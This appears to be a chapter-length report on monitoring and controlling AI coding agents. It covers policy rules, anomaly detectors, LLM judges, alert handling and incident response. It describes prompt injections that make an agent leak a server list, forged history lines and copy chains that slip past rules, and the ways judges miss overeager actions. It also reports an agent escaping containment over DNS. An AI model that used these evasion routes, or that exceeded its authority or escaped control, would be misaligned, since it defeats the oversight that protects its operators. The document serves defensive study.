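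Wang and colleagues report that their rules caught over 90 per cent of unsafe executions by a coding agent. They gave the agent risky instructions in 25 categories, and it tried to run 422 programs. The rules flagged 333 of these, or 79 per cent. The rate exceeds 90 per cent only after excluding two categories, with 58 programs in total, in which the agent's code lacked the flaw the instruction asked for. The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless.

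The rules were written from the benchmark's descriptions of each risk and were not tested on ordinary coding tasks, so the result is little evidence of how often they would raise false alarms in daily use. The rules for code also inspect the program's text. One looks for a program that both requests an unlisted site and outputs something, without checking whether the output came from that site.

### How Dogwood searches a history of events

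Brooker's refund policy in Cedar limited the size of each refund but not the number of refunds. Dogwood, an open-source language from AWS, extends Cedar with conditions on earlier tool calls. Wiggers reports in *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* that these conditions cover approvals, rate limits and running totals, so an owner could use them to stop an attacker from obtaining a hundred refunds of 499. AWS supports Dogwood in its AgentCore service, but Wiggers adds that the freely available reference interpreter is not ready for production use.

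AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes the gateway as the natural place for such limits, because every call passes through it. A gateway can enforce limits on refunds, but not on file copies inside the sandbox, which never reach it.

Sistla and colleagues tried to express their server-list example in Dogwood. If the agent copies files with a dedicated tool, one rule can forbid it from uploading any file it copied from data/servers.csv in the past 24 hours and has not overwritten since. But Dogwood logs events and does not label files. If the agent copies the list to a temporary file and then copies that file to the report, the log records the temporary file as the report's source, and the rule does not match. Catching two copies in a row would take a second rule, and catching three would take a third.

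If there are m ways to copy a file, covering chains of up to k copies requires

m + m² + … + mᵏ

patterns. With five ways to copy and chains of up to three copies, that is 155 patterns, and a chain of four copies would still get through. A single broad rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent read the server list. It would catch chains of any length, but would also block the harmless status.txt.

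With a general shell tool, Dogwood has even less information, because each event contains only the text of a command. A rule that forbids uploading after one particular copy command does not apply after a different command with the same effect. AWS's Strands Box, a sandbox built around Dogwood, reduces this problem by providing its own shell, which records the files each command reads and writes. It does not keep these records for other permitted programs, such as the archiving program tar.

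This comparison comes from the designers of a competing system. They did not run Dogwood or Strands Box on their benchmarks, partly because Strands Box's shell is too restricted for those benchmarks. The default 24-hour limit would also hardly matter to the shop, because its sandboxes last for a single run. A log of events is enough for rules about counts, amounts and approvals, so the owner does not need file labels for them.

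### Testing history rules on recorded attacks

Runtime verification checks a run against a formal rule about the order or timing of events. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied it to recorded runs from two collections of attacks, AgentDojo and STAC, without running any agent. STAC contains 483 chains of calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful step.

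They wrote five general rules. Each requires an earlier approval for one type of risky action, such as deleting something, moving money or sending data out. In logical notation, a violation is

risky(a) ∧ ¬◆approved(a)

where ◆ means "at some earlier time". The rules flagged 71.8 per cent of the STAC chains. On AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o as the agent, they flagged 70.1 per cent of the 1,931 successful attacks, but also 29.3 per cent of the 123 harmless runs. In about half of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, so a monitor could have intervened in time.

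The rules' dependence on earlier actions made no difference in the AgentDojo runs, because those runs contain no approvals. Every risky action therefore violated a rule, and a simple list of risky tools would have given the same result. In the banking tasks, where moving money is often the job, the rules flagged 97.4 per cent of the successful attacks and 79.2 per cent of the harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues therefore consider the general rules suitable for selecting runs for a person to review, but not for blocking.

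Approvals are missing from the AgentDojo runs because each run contains a single message from the user, who has no chance to approve anything the agent proposes later. In τ-bench, a collection of customer-service conversations, users gave permission before the agent made a change in 52.5 per cent of runs. Rules that require approval should work better there, but τ-bench has no labelled attacks for testing detection.

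A more specific rule gave better results on banking transfers. It flagged a transfer only if the recipient had not already appeared in the user's account data.

| Rule for transfers | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any transfer without an approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Any transfer to an unknown recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% |

The last column is based on only 25 harmless runs, so its exact rates are uncertain. It is clearer that the specific rule raises fewer false alarms than the general rule. It flags only transfers that the general rule also flags, so it cannot add false alarms, and it removed 75 of them in 700 harmless banking runs from many models.

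However, an attacker can sometimes edit the history that such a rule relies on. Kekatos and colleagues took each flagged banking run and added one line that presented the attacker's account as an existing contact, which made 94 per cent of the flagged transfers look legitimate. They then changed the rule to trust a recipient only if the account appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. The planted line no longer worked, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same.

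An attacker could probably still pass this rule by sending the user one cent first, because the rule also accepts earlier senders in the genuine account data as known. A stricter rule could accept only people the user has paid before. Similarly, if the shop has a rule that requires the developer to approve a comment, a sentence in a bug report claiming that approval must not satisfy it. The harness should accept approvals only from the developer's account and record them separately from the text the agent reads.

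### History rules for the shop

The shop's owner needs only a few rules about earlier actions. They can be as follows:

```
labels      data/servers.csv is staff-only
            anything a program writes after opening it is staff-only
            the context becomes staff-only when a command that read
              staff-only data returns a result
comments    context public:      one comment in the agent's own words
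            context staff-only:  one of three fixed sentences
packages    list not in sandbox: any package in the registry
            list in sandbox:     at most five, from a set of 100
export      only if the tests passed after the last edit to the code
```

The kernel sensor in the microVM can report which programs opened the list or a file derived from it, but the harness has to keep the context's label because the kernel cannot connect text that a program prints to a new command that contains it. The text leaves the microVM and passes through the model before it comes back in the command.

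The package rule depends on whether the file is in the sandbox, not on whether the agent has read it. A script could open the file and contact the registry within a fraction of a second, before the harness updates its label. The proxy should therefore apply the stricter rule from the start of the run.

Under these rules, the agent could explain the rounding repair in its own words. During the status-page repair, it could open the list, download a file-parsing package from the approved set, and finish by posting the sentence stating that the bug is fixed. If a stranger's report persuaded the agent to open the list, the agent could still post only one of the three sentences.

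The agent could still leak data through its choice of packages. Each choice among 100 packages can carry about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100), so five choices can carry about 33. That is enough for the numerical address of one internal server, if the attacker can find out which packages the agent requested. The owner could close this leak by installing the approved packages in advance and removing the registry from the proxy's list for such runs.

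None of these rules can check content. A patch with a back door can pass every test the export rule requires. Once the agent has read the list, it can be allowed to explain a repair only if something else checks what the explanation reveals.

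## Detecting harmful actions that the rules allow

The shop's rules let the agent apply any patch that passes the tests, and post a comment in its own words if it has not read the server list. Some of these actions may still be harmful. Detectors look for signs of harm, so they miss some harmful actions and flag some harmless ones. A detector may flag actions that are suspicious in any run, compare a run with a learned profile of normal behaviour, or use a second language model to judge the agent's proposed actions.

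### Acts that are suspect in any run

Magallon proposes rules against acts that are always suspicious, such as reading login keys, connecting to an address known to be malicious, and running tools that intruders use after a break-in. These rules need no recordings of normal behaviour, so they work from the first run, and an investigator can tell exactly why one raised an alert.

He wrote his sample rule for Falco, an open-source program that checks system calls against written rules. Adapted to the shop, it looks like this:

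```
- rule: Agent opens a credential file
  desc: The agent's account opened a file that may hold keys
  condition: >
    user.name = agent
    and evt.type in (open, openat, openat2)
    and (fd.name contains credentials
         or fd.name endswith .env
         or fd.name startswith /home/agent/.ssh
         or fd.name startswith /home/agent/.aws)
  output: "%proc.cmdline opened %fd.name"
  priority: CRITICAL
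```

The condition matches when the agent's account (user.name) makes a file-opening call (evt.type) and the file's path (fd.name) passes any of the four tests. Magallon's original would never have raised an alert in the shop because it applies only to containers whose image name contains "ai-agent" and checks for keys in the administrator's home directory. The shop's agent runs in a microVM under an ordinary account.

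Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix the login form, which rejects passwords containing a space. The form's code is in /workspace/src/credentials.py. The rule raises a critical alert when the agent opens this file, and may raise more each time the tests load it. The owner could limit the first two path tests to files outside /workspace. This weakens the shop's monitoring little, because the owner has already left .env files, private keys and access tokens out of the workspace. In a repository that still contained them, the same exception would make the rule miss real thefts.

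Since the sandbox holds no real keys, the owner can also put a fake one in /home/agent/.ssh. No repair needs this file, so a program that opens it is probably searching the whole disk or looking for keys.

Such rules cover only what their authors foresaw. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching for other access tokens in configuration files and environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts. A program can print its own environment variables without opening a credential file, so the Falco rule would miss that part of the search.

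### How TraceAegis learns a workflow

A learned profile might catch acts that nobody thought to forbid. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) profiles an agent's tool calls instead of its system calls, using the order, inputs and outputs that a gateway logged.

One of their agents works for a clinic. It reads a patient's description of symptoms, recommends departments and fetches a checklist for each visit. Suppose the log contains two harmless runs for patients with both ankle pain and psychological discomfort:

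keywords → recommendation → orthopaedics → psychiatry

keywords → recommendation → psychiatry → orthopaedics

TraceAegis builds and uses its profile as follows:

1. It gives each tool a level, starting with the tool's earliest position in any run. Orthopaedics and psychiatry both get level 3, because each came third once. It then lowers levels where necessary to make them consistent across all the runs.
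2. It splits each run into units that follow the levels. Both runs above yield the same two units, one ending in orthopaedics and the other in psychiatry.
3. A language model works out the conditions for each unit and merges those from similar runs. For example, it may find that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.
4. For a new run, TraceAegis checks whether each unit appeared in the recordings. If they all did, a language model checks whether the conditions fit.

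A run that fetched a checklist before looking up any symptoms would fail the check on order. A run that sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would pass the check on order but fail the check on conditions.

The levels greatly reduce what the profile has to contain. With 18 departments, there are 18 × 17 × 16 = 4,896 possible sequences of visits to three of them, but 18 units cover every sequence. When Liu and colleagues removed the levels, accuracy in the clinic fell from 96.5 to 70.8 per cent with the model DeepSeek-V3, and from 94.7 to 42.0 per cent with GPT-OSS-120B.

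### TraceAegis's results

Liu and colleagues also built an agent that files a company's purchase requests with the right division. For each agent, they generated 1,300 harmless and 300 abnormal runs. Half of the abnormal runs departed from the usual workflow because of an improper request or a malicious tool result. The other half followed a familiar order of steps but contained a wrong match, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

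The results below are for DeepSeek-V3, first judging runs by itself and then as part of TraceAegis. The number of harmless runs flagged and the total of 300 harmless runs for each agent follow from the published precision and accuracy.

| Agent | Detector | Abnormal runs caught, of 300 | Harmless runs flagged, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Model alone | 233 | 15 |
| Clinic | TraceAegis | 289 | 10 |
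| Purchasing | Model alone | 227 | 12 |
| Purchasing | TraceAegis | 280 | 21 |

The profile helped in both cases, though in purchasing it also caused more false alarms. TraceAegis caught all 150 purchasing runs that departed from the workflow with each of the five models it used. Wrong matches were harder to catch because detecting them depends on the model's judgement. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B-IT, TraceAegis caught only 64 of the 150 wrong matches in purchasing, and in the clinic it flagged about 108 of the 300 harmless runs.

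Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on a company's production agent for finding software vulnerabilities. The company's testers planted 140 anomalies in the agent's sequence of steps, and TraceAegis detected 132. In one anomaly, the agent wrote its report before checking the code while it ran. The paper doesn't report a false-positive rate for this trial, and a company would need that rate before using the detector every day.

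### How ProbGuard estimates future risk

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) is designed to warn of harm before it occurs. In its household example, a robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of answers is a state, and the expert marks some states as unsafe.

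ProbGuard then counts how often recorded runs moved from one state to another. The estimated probability of moving from state i to state j is

P(i → j) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

where nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from i to j, nᵢ is the number of all recorded moves from i, and kᵢ is the number of states that could follow i. Adding 1 to each count prevents a possible but unrecorded move from getting a probability of zero.

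These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. ProbGuard uses it to calculate the probability of never reaching an unsafe state, and intervenes if the result falls below a threshold. Suppose the agent has left the kitchen with the stove on. At each step, it returns with probability 0.7, stays away within the time limit with probability 0.2, and exceeds the limit with probability 0.1. If returning always ends the danger, the probability r of ever exceeding the limit satisfies

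r = 0.1 + 0.2r

so r is 0.125 and the probability of remaining safe is 0.875. ProbGuard would intervene with a threshold of 0.9 but not with one of 0.7.

### ProbGuard's results

The researchers tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. They recorded 30 runs of each task to build its model. ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added a warning to its context so that the agent could change its plan.

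| Response to risk | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all the harm, but also most of the useful work. Warning the agent was a better compromise, at least when it was trying to be safe, though a deceived agent might ignore the warning.

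ProbGuard was also tested on a driving simulator whose software combines neural networks with handwritten rules and contains no language model. It warned of the violation in all seven dangerous scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation. The false-alarm rate rose to 75 per cent at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.7 it warned on every safe drive, so its warnings could not distinguish dangerous drives from safe ones.

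Wang, Poskitt and colleagues concede that 30 runs are too few for a formal guarantee. They calculate that estimating all such probabilities to within 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs for each household model.

Another problem is that the shop's recordings would probably contain no successful attacks. Suppose they contain 184 moves from a state in which the agent has read the server list, none of them to disclosure, and that four states could follow. The formula then gives disclosure a probability of 1/188, or about 0.5 per cent. That number comes from the 1 added to the count and doesn't measure how often strangers will attack. In the household tests, about 40 per cent of unmonitored runs were unsafe, so there were many more unsafe examples to learn from.

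### Do these results rescue baselines?

Magallon's claim about baselines needed an experiment like TraceAegis, which builds a profile from an agent's own tool calls. The experiment shows that the claim is too broad, because a learned baseline can work well for an agent that repeats one workflow, even if a language model chooses each step.

However, the tested jobs were very narrow. Liu and colleagues describe the clinic agent's workflow as fixed, and its harmless runs averaged fewer than five tool calls. The purchasing job branches by division and budget size. The vulnerability finder can choose its sources more freely but goes through the same main stages each time. ProbGuard learned a separate model for each household task. These agents are closer to the checkout service than to a coding agent, so the tests don't contradict Magallon's claim about an agent with a shell and an open-ended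 job.

For the shop's coding agent, a profile of tool calls would consist almost entirely of shell commands. The important differences are in the text of the commands, so TraceAegis would depend almost entirely on the language model that checks conditions. ProbGuard would need an expert to choose conditions that cover every kind of repair. Even for a narrow agent, harmful behavior can resemble the normal profile.

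### What auto mode gives its judge

If a detector for open-ended work has to interpret commands anyway, it can use a language model directly. Claude Code's auto mode does this. Anthropic developed it for users who were tired of approving permission requests or had turned them off.

Auto mode allows file reading, searching and edits inside the project folder without checks. A second model, the judge, decides whether to allow most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests. Auto mode also suspends any user setting that permits every Python command, because that would let the agent run almost anything unchecked.

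The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but neither the agent's own explanations nor the results of its tools. In the attack on the shop, it would receive the following:

| Item | Given to the judge? |
|---|---|
| The developer's request to fix the bug in the report | Yes |
| The stranger's report | No |
| The call that opens data/servers.csv | Yes |
| The contents of the file | No |
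| The agent's explanation that the reporter needs the list | No |
| The call that posts the comment, including its text | Yes |

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the judge so that they cannot sway its decision toward a bad one. It also withholds tool results, because planted text usually arrives in them. The judge can still detect that a request to fix a bug does not justify publicly posting a list of servers. But it cannot always determine where a value came from. For example, if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the judge cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

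Anthropic tried giving the judge other combinations of inputs. Adding explanations and tool results made the judge worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Removing the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the judge then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

The judge's instructions contain more than twenty rules on what to block, such as sending internal data outside, disabling logs and bypassing reviews. They also tell the judge to treat anything the agent decided for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" does not authorise deleting branches on a shared server.

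### Auto mode's error rates

The judge works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, a second stage evaluates the same information again, this time writing out its reasoning, and may reverse the decision. Anthropic measured both stages with its Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge.

| Error | Test cases | First stage alone | Both stages |
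|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless action blocked | 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager action missed | 52 real actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data theft missed | 1,000 synthetic actions | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets through some harmful actions that the first stage caught.

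The 17 per cent figure is imprecise because it is based on only 52 overeager actions, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, one user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request but had not asked it to overwrite the code's history.

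The 0.4 per cent rate of wrong refusals applies to single actions. If a run contains 50 actions and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong refusal is 1 − 0.996⁵⁰, or about 18 per cent. To keep such errors from ending the run, auto mode returns the reason for each refusal to the agent, which can then try a safer way. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, auto mode escalates to a person, or ends the process if nobody is available.

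Anthropic adds a separate detector that scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them. This protects the agent, which, unlike the judge, has to read those results.

### How Codex auto-review differs

OpenAI's Codex uses a judge only when the agent asks to cross the sandbox boundary, for example to contact a blocked site or edit a file outside the permitted folders. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them without review. The judge approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

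According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, the judge receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. It can also look up missing information without changing anything. OpenAI withholds the agent's hidden reasoning from the judge, but the documentation does not explain why.

OpenAI's judge sees tool results and the agent's own account of its work, so it can check where a job number came from, which Anthropic's judge often cannot. However, text planted in the tool results, or the agent's account, could mislead it. Anthropic's test favoured withholding both, but the reported result covers only overeager actions and Anthropic's own judge, so it does not establish which choice is safer for Codex.

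In OpenAI's tests, the judge approved 99.1 per cent of requests that users had approved, a false-positive rate of 0.9 per cent if all of those requests were harmless. It missed 9.7 per cent of synthetic overeager actions and 0.7 per cent of synthetic prompt injections aimed at running code or sending data out. The miss rate on prompt injections rose to 9.8 per cent when destructive deletions and data tampering were included, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional cases not serious enough to block. The judge refused at least one action in 96.1 per cent of runs in a set of difficult attacks.

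These rates do not show that OpenAI's judge is better than Anthropic's. OpenAI's overeager actions were synthetic, while Anthropic's came from real sessions. OpenAI's judge also reviews only requests to leave the sandbox, not what the agent does inside it.

### Later tests of both judges

Independent researchers soon reported a much worse result for auto mode. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous requests in 128 scenarios. According to BestHub's summary, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81 per cent) and blocked 22 of the 111 harmless ones (20 per cent).

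The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 misses never reached the judge, because auto mode allows some kinds of action without sending them to it. Of the actions that reached the judge, it missed 70 per cent of the excessive ones and blocked 32 per cent of the harmless ones. Claude Opus labelled the actions and people checked its labels. The requests were deliberately ambiguous, so the miss rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use. But unclear requests are common, and Anthropic had also found that the judge often misjudges consent.

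*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, gives newer figures. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had attacked the judge with synthetic cases. Anthropic then gave the judge more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On attacks that Anthropic had never received, the improved judge caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement extended beyond the attacks Anthropic knew about.

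In another test, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their permission requests. They refused it in 13.6 per cent of cases, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than a developer would be at work, but that would not affect the judge's miss rate of 11 per cent.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 per cent, or about two in 2,160 attempts, succeeded against the same models with no permission checks, so there were almost no successful attacks for the judge to prevent. The test was more informative for Codex, where auto-review reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.0 to 5.8 per cent. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since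 released a new version of auto-review.

Both companies warn that their judges offer no guarantees. A judge is a language model, so it can misinterpret a request or accept a misleading justification. It may also lack the information it needs. In Sistla and colleagues' comparison of a judge with Tether, the judge missed attacks hidden inside scripts for this reason.

### Matching detectors to the job

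Suppose the shop adds an agent that only sorts bug reports, with one tool for reading a report and another for assigning a category. The owner can write down the permitted order in a minute instead of learning it from recordings. A learned profile is more useful when a fixed workflow has many branches, as in purchasing, where the agent has 48 tools for submitting requests. The owner then needs plenty of harmless recordings, and new ones whenever the workflow changes. Somebody should review the recordings before TraceAegis learns from them, because it never removes a learned relation between tools and would treat the pattern of any harmful run among them as normal.

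For the coding agent, the owner can use the Falco rule and the fake key, but should not rely on a profile of tool sequences. A judge is most useful where the agent's work leaves the sandbox, as in Codex. The shop's agent has to choose a fixed sentence once it has read the server list. The owner could instead let it propose a comment in its own words. Ordinary software would first search the comment for every server name and address in the list. A judge would then decide whether the comment reveals anything else, using the developer's request and the agent's tool calls but not the stranger's report.

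If either check refused the comment, the harness would post one of the fixed sentences instead. After a false alarm, the reader would lose only an explanation, so the owner could make the judge very strict. In Anthropic's tests, using the first stage alone would have reduced the share of data thefts missed from 5.7 to 1.8 per cent, but would also have blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. That false-alarm rate is too high for checking every shell command but acceptable for one comment per run.

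Anyone can post a bug report, so an attacker can try repeatedly. If a judge missed 5.7 per cent of attempts and each attempt was independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 50 per cent on the twelfth attempt. With a miss rate of 1.8 per cent, it would pass 50 per cent on the 39th. If disclosing the list would do serious damage, the owner should keep the fixed sentences and do without the explanations.

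The comment check would not catch a back door in a patch. Auto mode would not catch it at the time of the edit either, because it allows changes inside the project folder without consulting the judge. Anthropic allows this because people can review such changes afterwards, so somebody in the shop has to read the patch before another machine runs it.

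## Handling alerts, approvals and recovery

The shop now gets alerts from several sources, including the Falco rule, the fake key and the check on comments. Somebody has to decide what happens after each alert, and most alerts will be false even if the detectors are good.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs, of which ten are hostile. The company's monitor catches all ten but also flags 4.7 per cent of the harmless runs, the share that Tether blocked in tests. That produces about 4,700 false alerts (0.047 × 99,990), so only 10 of about 4,710 alerts, or 0.2 per cent, are real. If an investigator spends ten minutes on each alert, reviewing them all takes about 785 hours, or 20 working weeks.

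Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), explained why people find this surprising. They tend to judge an alarm by the accuracy of the detector and ignore the base rate, which is how often attacks occur at all. If b is the share of runs that are hostile, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

share of alerts that are real = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

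When the base rate b is tiny, the false-positive rate f matters much more than the recall r. In the example, halving recall lowers the share of real alerts from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth raises it to about 2 per cent. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor would have to flag no more than one harmless run in 10,000.

Axelsson's example was a small network that produced a million log records a day, with two intrusions that affected ten records each. Even a detector that caught every intrusive record would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2 per cent of alarms would be real, and he expected the operator to ignore them all. He had no experiments from computer security to support this and relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper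 mills, which suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm once half of its warnings are false.

The shop has far fewer runs. If its agent does 40 repairs a week, the same monitor raises about two false alerts a week, and a developer can investigate both. But if one run in 10,000 is hostile, the first real alert comes after nearly five years on average, by which time the developers will have dismissed about 470 false ones.

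The company can improve these odds by choosing which alerts reach a person. Suppose all ten hostile runs are among the 5,000 in which the agent read text from strangers. If investigators handle only alerts from those 5,000 runs, they get ten real alerts and about 235 false ones, so about 4 per cent are real. But they would give less attention to harm that involves no attacker, such as an agent deleting too much while trying to help.

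### Errors over a long run

False alerts add up over a run, as auto mode's wrong refusals do. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless actions and the errors are independent, about 18 per cent of runs with 200 harmless actions (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) have at least one false alert. To flag only 1 per cent of such runs, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than one action in 20,000.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If a rule wrongly flags the command that runs the shop's tests, it will do so every time the agent tests a change. Errors then affect fewer runs, but each affected run has many alerts. Whether or not the errors are independent, 100,000 runs of this length would produce about 20,000 false alerts.

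### Log, block, ask or stop

The owner can respond to an alert by logging it, blocking the one action, asking a person or stopping the run. Let p be the probability that the alert is real, H the harm that the response would prevent and C the cost of responding to a false alarm. The response is worthwhile if

pH > (1 − p)C

The company's example has 470 false alerts for every real one, so the harm prevented by a real alert, measured in working time, has to be more than 470 times the time spent on a false one. Some plausible times per false alert give the following thresholds.

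| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Harm needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Log the action | Almost nothing | Almost none, but logging prevents nothing by itself |
| Block the action and let the agent try another way | 20 seconds | 2.6 hours |
| Ask a person, who investigates | 10 minutes | 78 hours |
| Stop the run | 1 hour of lost work | 470 hours |

Blocking is the best response to many uncertain alerts, provided the agent has a safe alternative. Anthropic reports that when auto mode wrongly refuses an action, the agent usually needs only one retry. However, an attacker who controls the agent can also retry, so the harness needs to limit the number of refusals, as auto mode does. Several refusals are stronger evidence of an attack than one, but they aren't conclusive, because an agent may keep proposing the same harmless command.

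An automatic stop makes sense when a run does something that harmless runs almost never do. If one of 100,000 harmless runs and five of the ten hostile runs opened the fake key, five of the six alerts would be real. The fake key would miss the other five attacks, so it can only supplement broader detectors. The owner can log those detectors' alerts or block the actions that trigger them.

### What repeated prompts do to approval

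The threshold for asking a person assumes that the person recognises every real attack, which Anthropic's data give reason to doubt. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, up from the 93 per cent it reported in March.

Most prompts concern harmless commands, so even a careful reader would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate does not prove that people approve without reading. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers, which included planted dangerous commands. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester received only one such command, so differences between testers may explain part of the decline, but a decline is also what we would expect if people get used to approving.

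Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. About 43 per cent had a standing rule that allowed every command for an interpreter such as Python.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. A language model graded the harm. Users chose the mode themselves, so they may have used manual approval for riskier work.

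Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. They may read a plan more carefully because it arrives once and describes the whole task, but they may also reject it for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the design. Asking users rarely, and about something they understand, is at least a reasonable way to get a considered answer.

### Which actions deserve a person's approval

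An action should require human approval if it is hard to undo, happens rarely, and depends on something the approver knows and the software does not. A written rule is better suited to downloads of common packages, which happen constantly and about which the developer usually has no special knowledge. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for important changes to production systems.

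The shop needs only two approvals in most runs. Before the agent starts, the developer decides whether the repair needs data/servers.csv. After it finishes, somebody reads the patch before another machine runs it. The owner could add a third approval for the occasional run where the agent has read the server list and has a useful explanation to post. The developer would then read the proposed comment and decide whether it reveals anything.

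The harness, not the agent, should write the approval request, because text planted in a bug report can influence how the agent describes its own action. The request should also state the action's effects where the software can determine them. A developer can judge the risk of "open the server list, then contact the package registry" much more easily than that of "run python parse.py".

An approval should cover only the action the person saw. If the developer approves running parse.py and the agent then changes the script, a standing permission for that command would also cover the new version, which might upload the file. The NVIDIA team's rule against reusing approvals for network connections therefore makes sense for commands too. Auto mode missed some harmful actions because its judge treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent.

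For a comment, the harness could store this approval:

```
approved by   dev-04, at 14:20
run           482-3
action        post one comment on report 482
text          fingerprint of the exact comment
valid         ten minutes, one use
```

If the agent changes even one word of an approved action, the harness has to ask again. This protection only works if few actions need approval, because an owner who is asked about every shell command would get into the habit of approving without reading. The owner can keep requests rare with narrow permanent rules, such as one that allows downloads from an approved set of packages.

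### The first minutes after a serious alert

Zhang and colleagues argue that operators should expect agents to be compromised as part of normal operation and prepare a response in advance. OpenAI's incident of 20 September 2026, in which an agent used DNS to reach an outside chatbot, shows the risk of responding slowly. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report on the company's findings, monitoring detected the access after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run only after about two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed.

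Responders had also misread some alerts. When an agent did not get the information it was looking for, they took this to mean it had failed to reach the outside service, although its requests had got through. For the shop, this means checking the proxy's connection log instead of inferring from the agent's results whether it reached an outside service.

Suppose the shop's agent opens the fake key during a repair. The owner could respond in this order:

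1. **Pause the run.** The harness stops calling the model, the host freezes the whole microVM, and the proxy refuses its requests. Freezing only the agent's main process could leave a background script running.
2. **Revoke the credentials.** The owner cancels the issue tracker's key and any other key the run could use. If every run has its own key, other repairs can continue.
3. **Preserve the trace.** The log is already on another machine. The owner also copies the microVM's disk and memory, which may contain a script or a message that never reached the log.
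4. **Find everything the run started.** This includes child processes, scheduled jobs, other agents that received work from it, and build servers that ran its code.
5. **Undo the changes.** Only now does the owner delete the microVM, withdraw the patch and remove any comment.

Pausing the agent comes first because it prevents further harm through the microVM, and the owner can resume the agent if the alert turns out to be false. Killing the agent would destroy the contents of its memory. Revoking its keys cannot wait for a full investigation, because an attacker may have copied one to another machine. Undoing the agent's actions comes last because it can overwrite evidence.

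As with the connected CaMeL agents, a helper can mistake the main agent's instruction for a request from the user. Claude Code therefore checks a task when the main agent delegates it and reviews the helper's actions when the helper returns. If the result is suspicious, Claude Code still passes it to the main agent but attaches a warning. If the shop used helpers, its owner would have to look for suspicious results in the context of every agent that received them.

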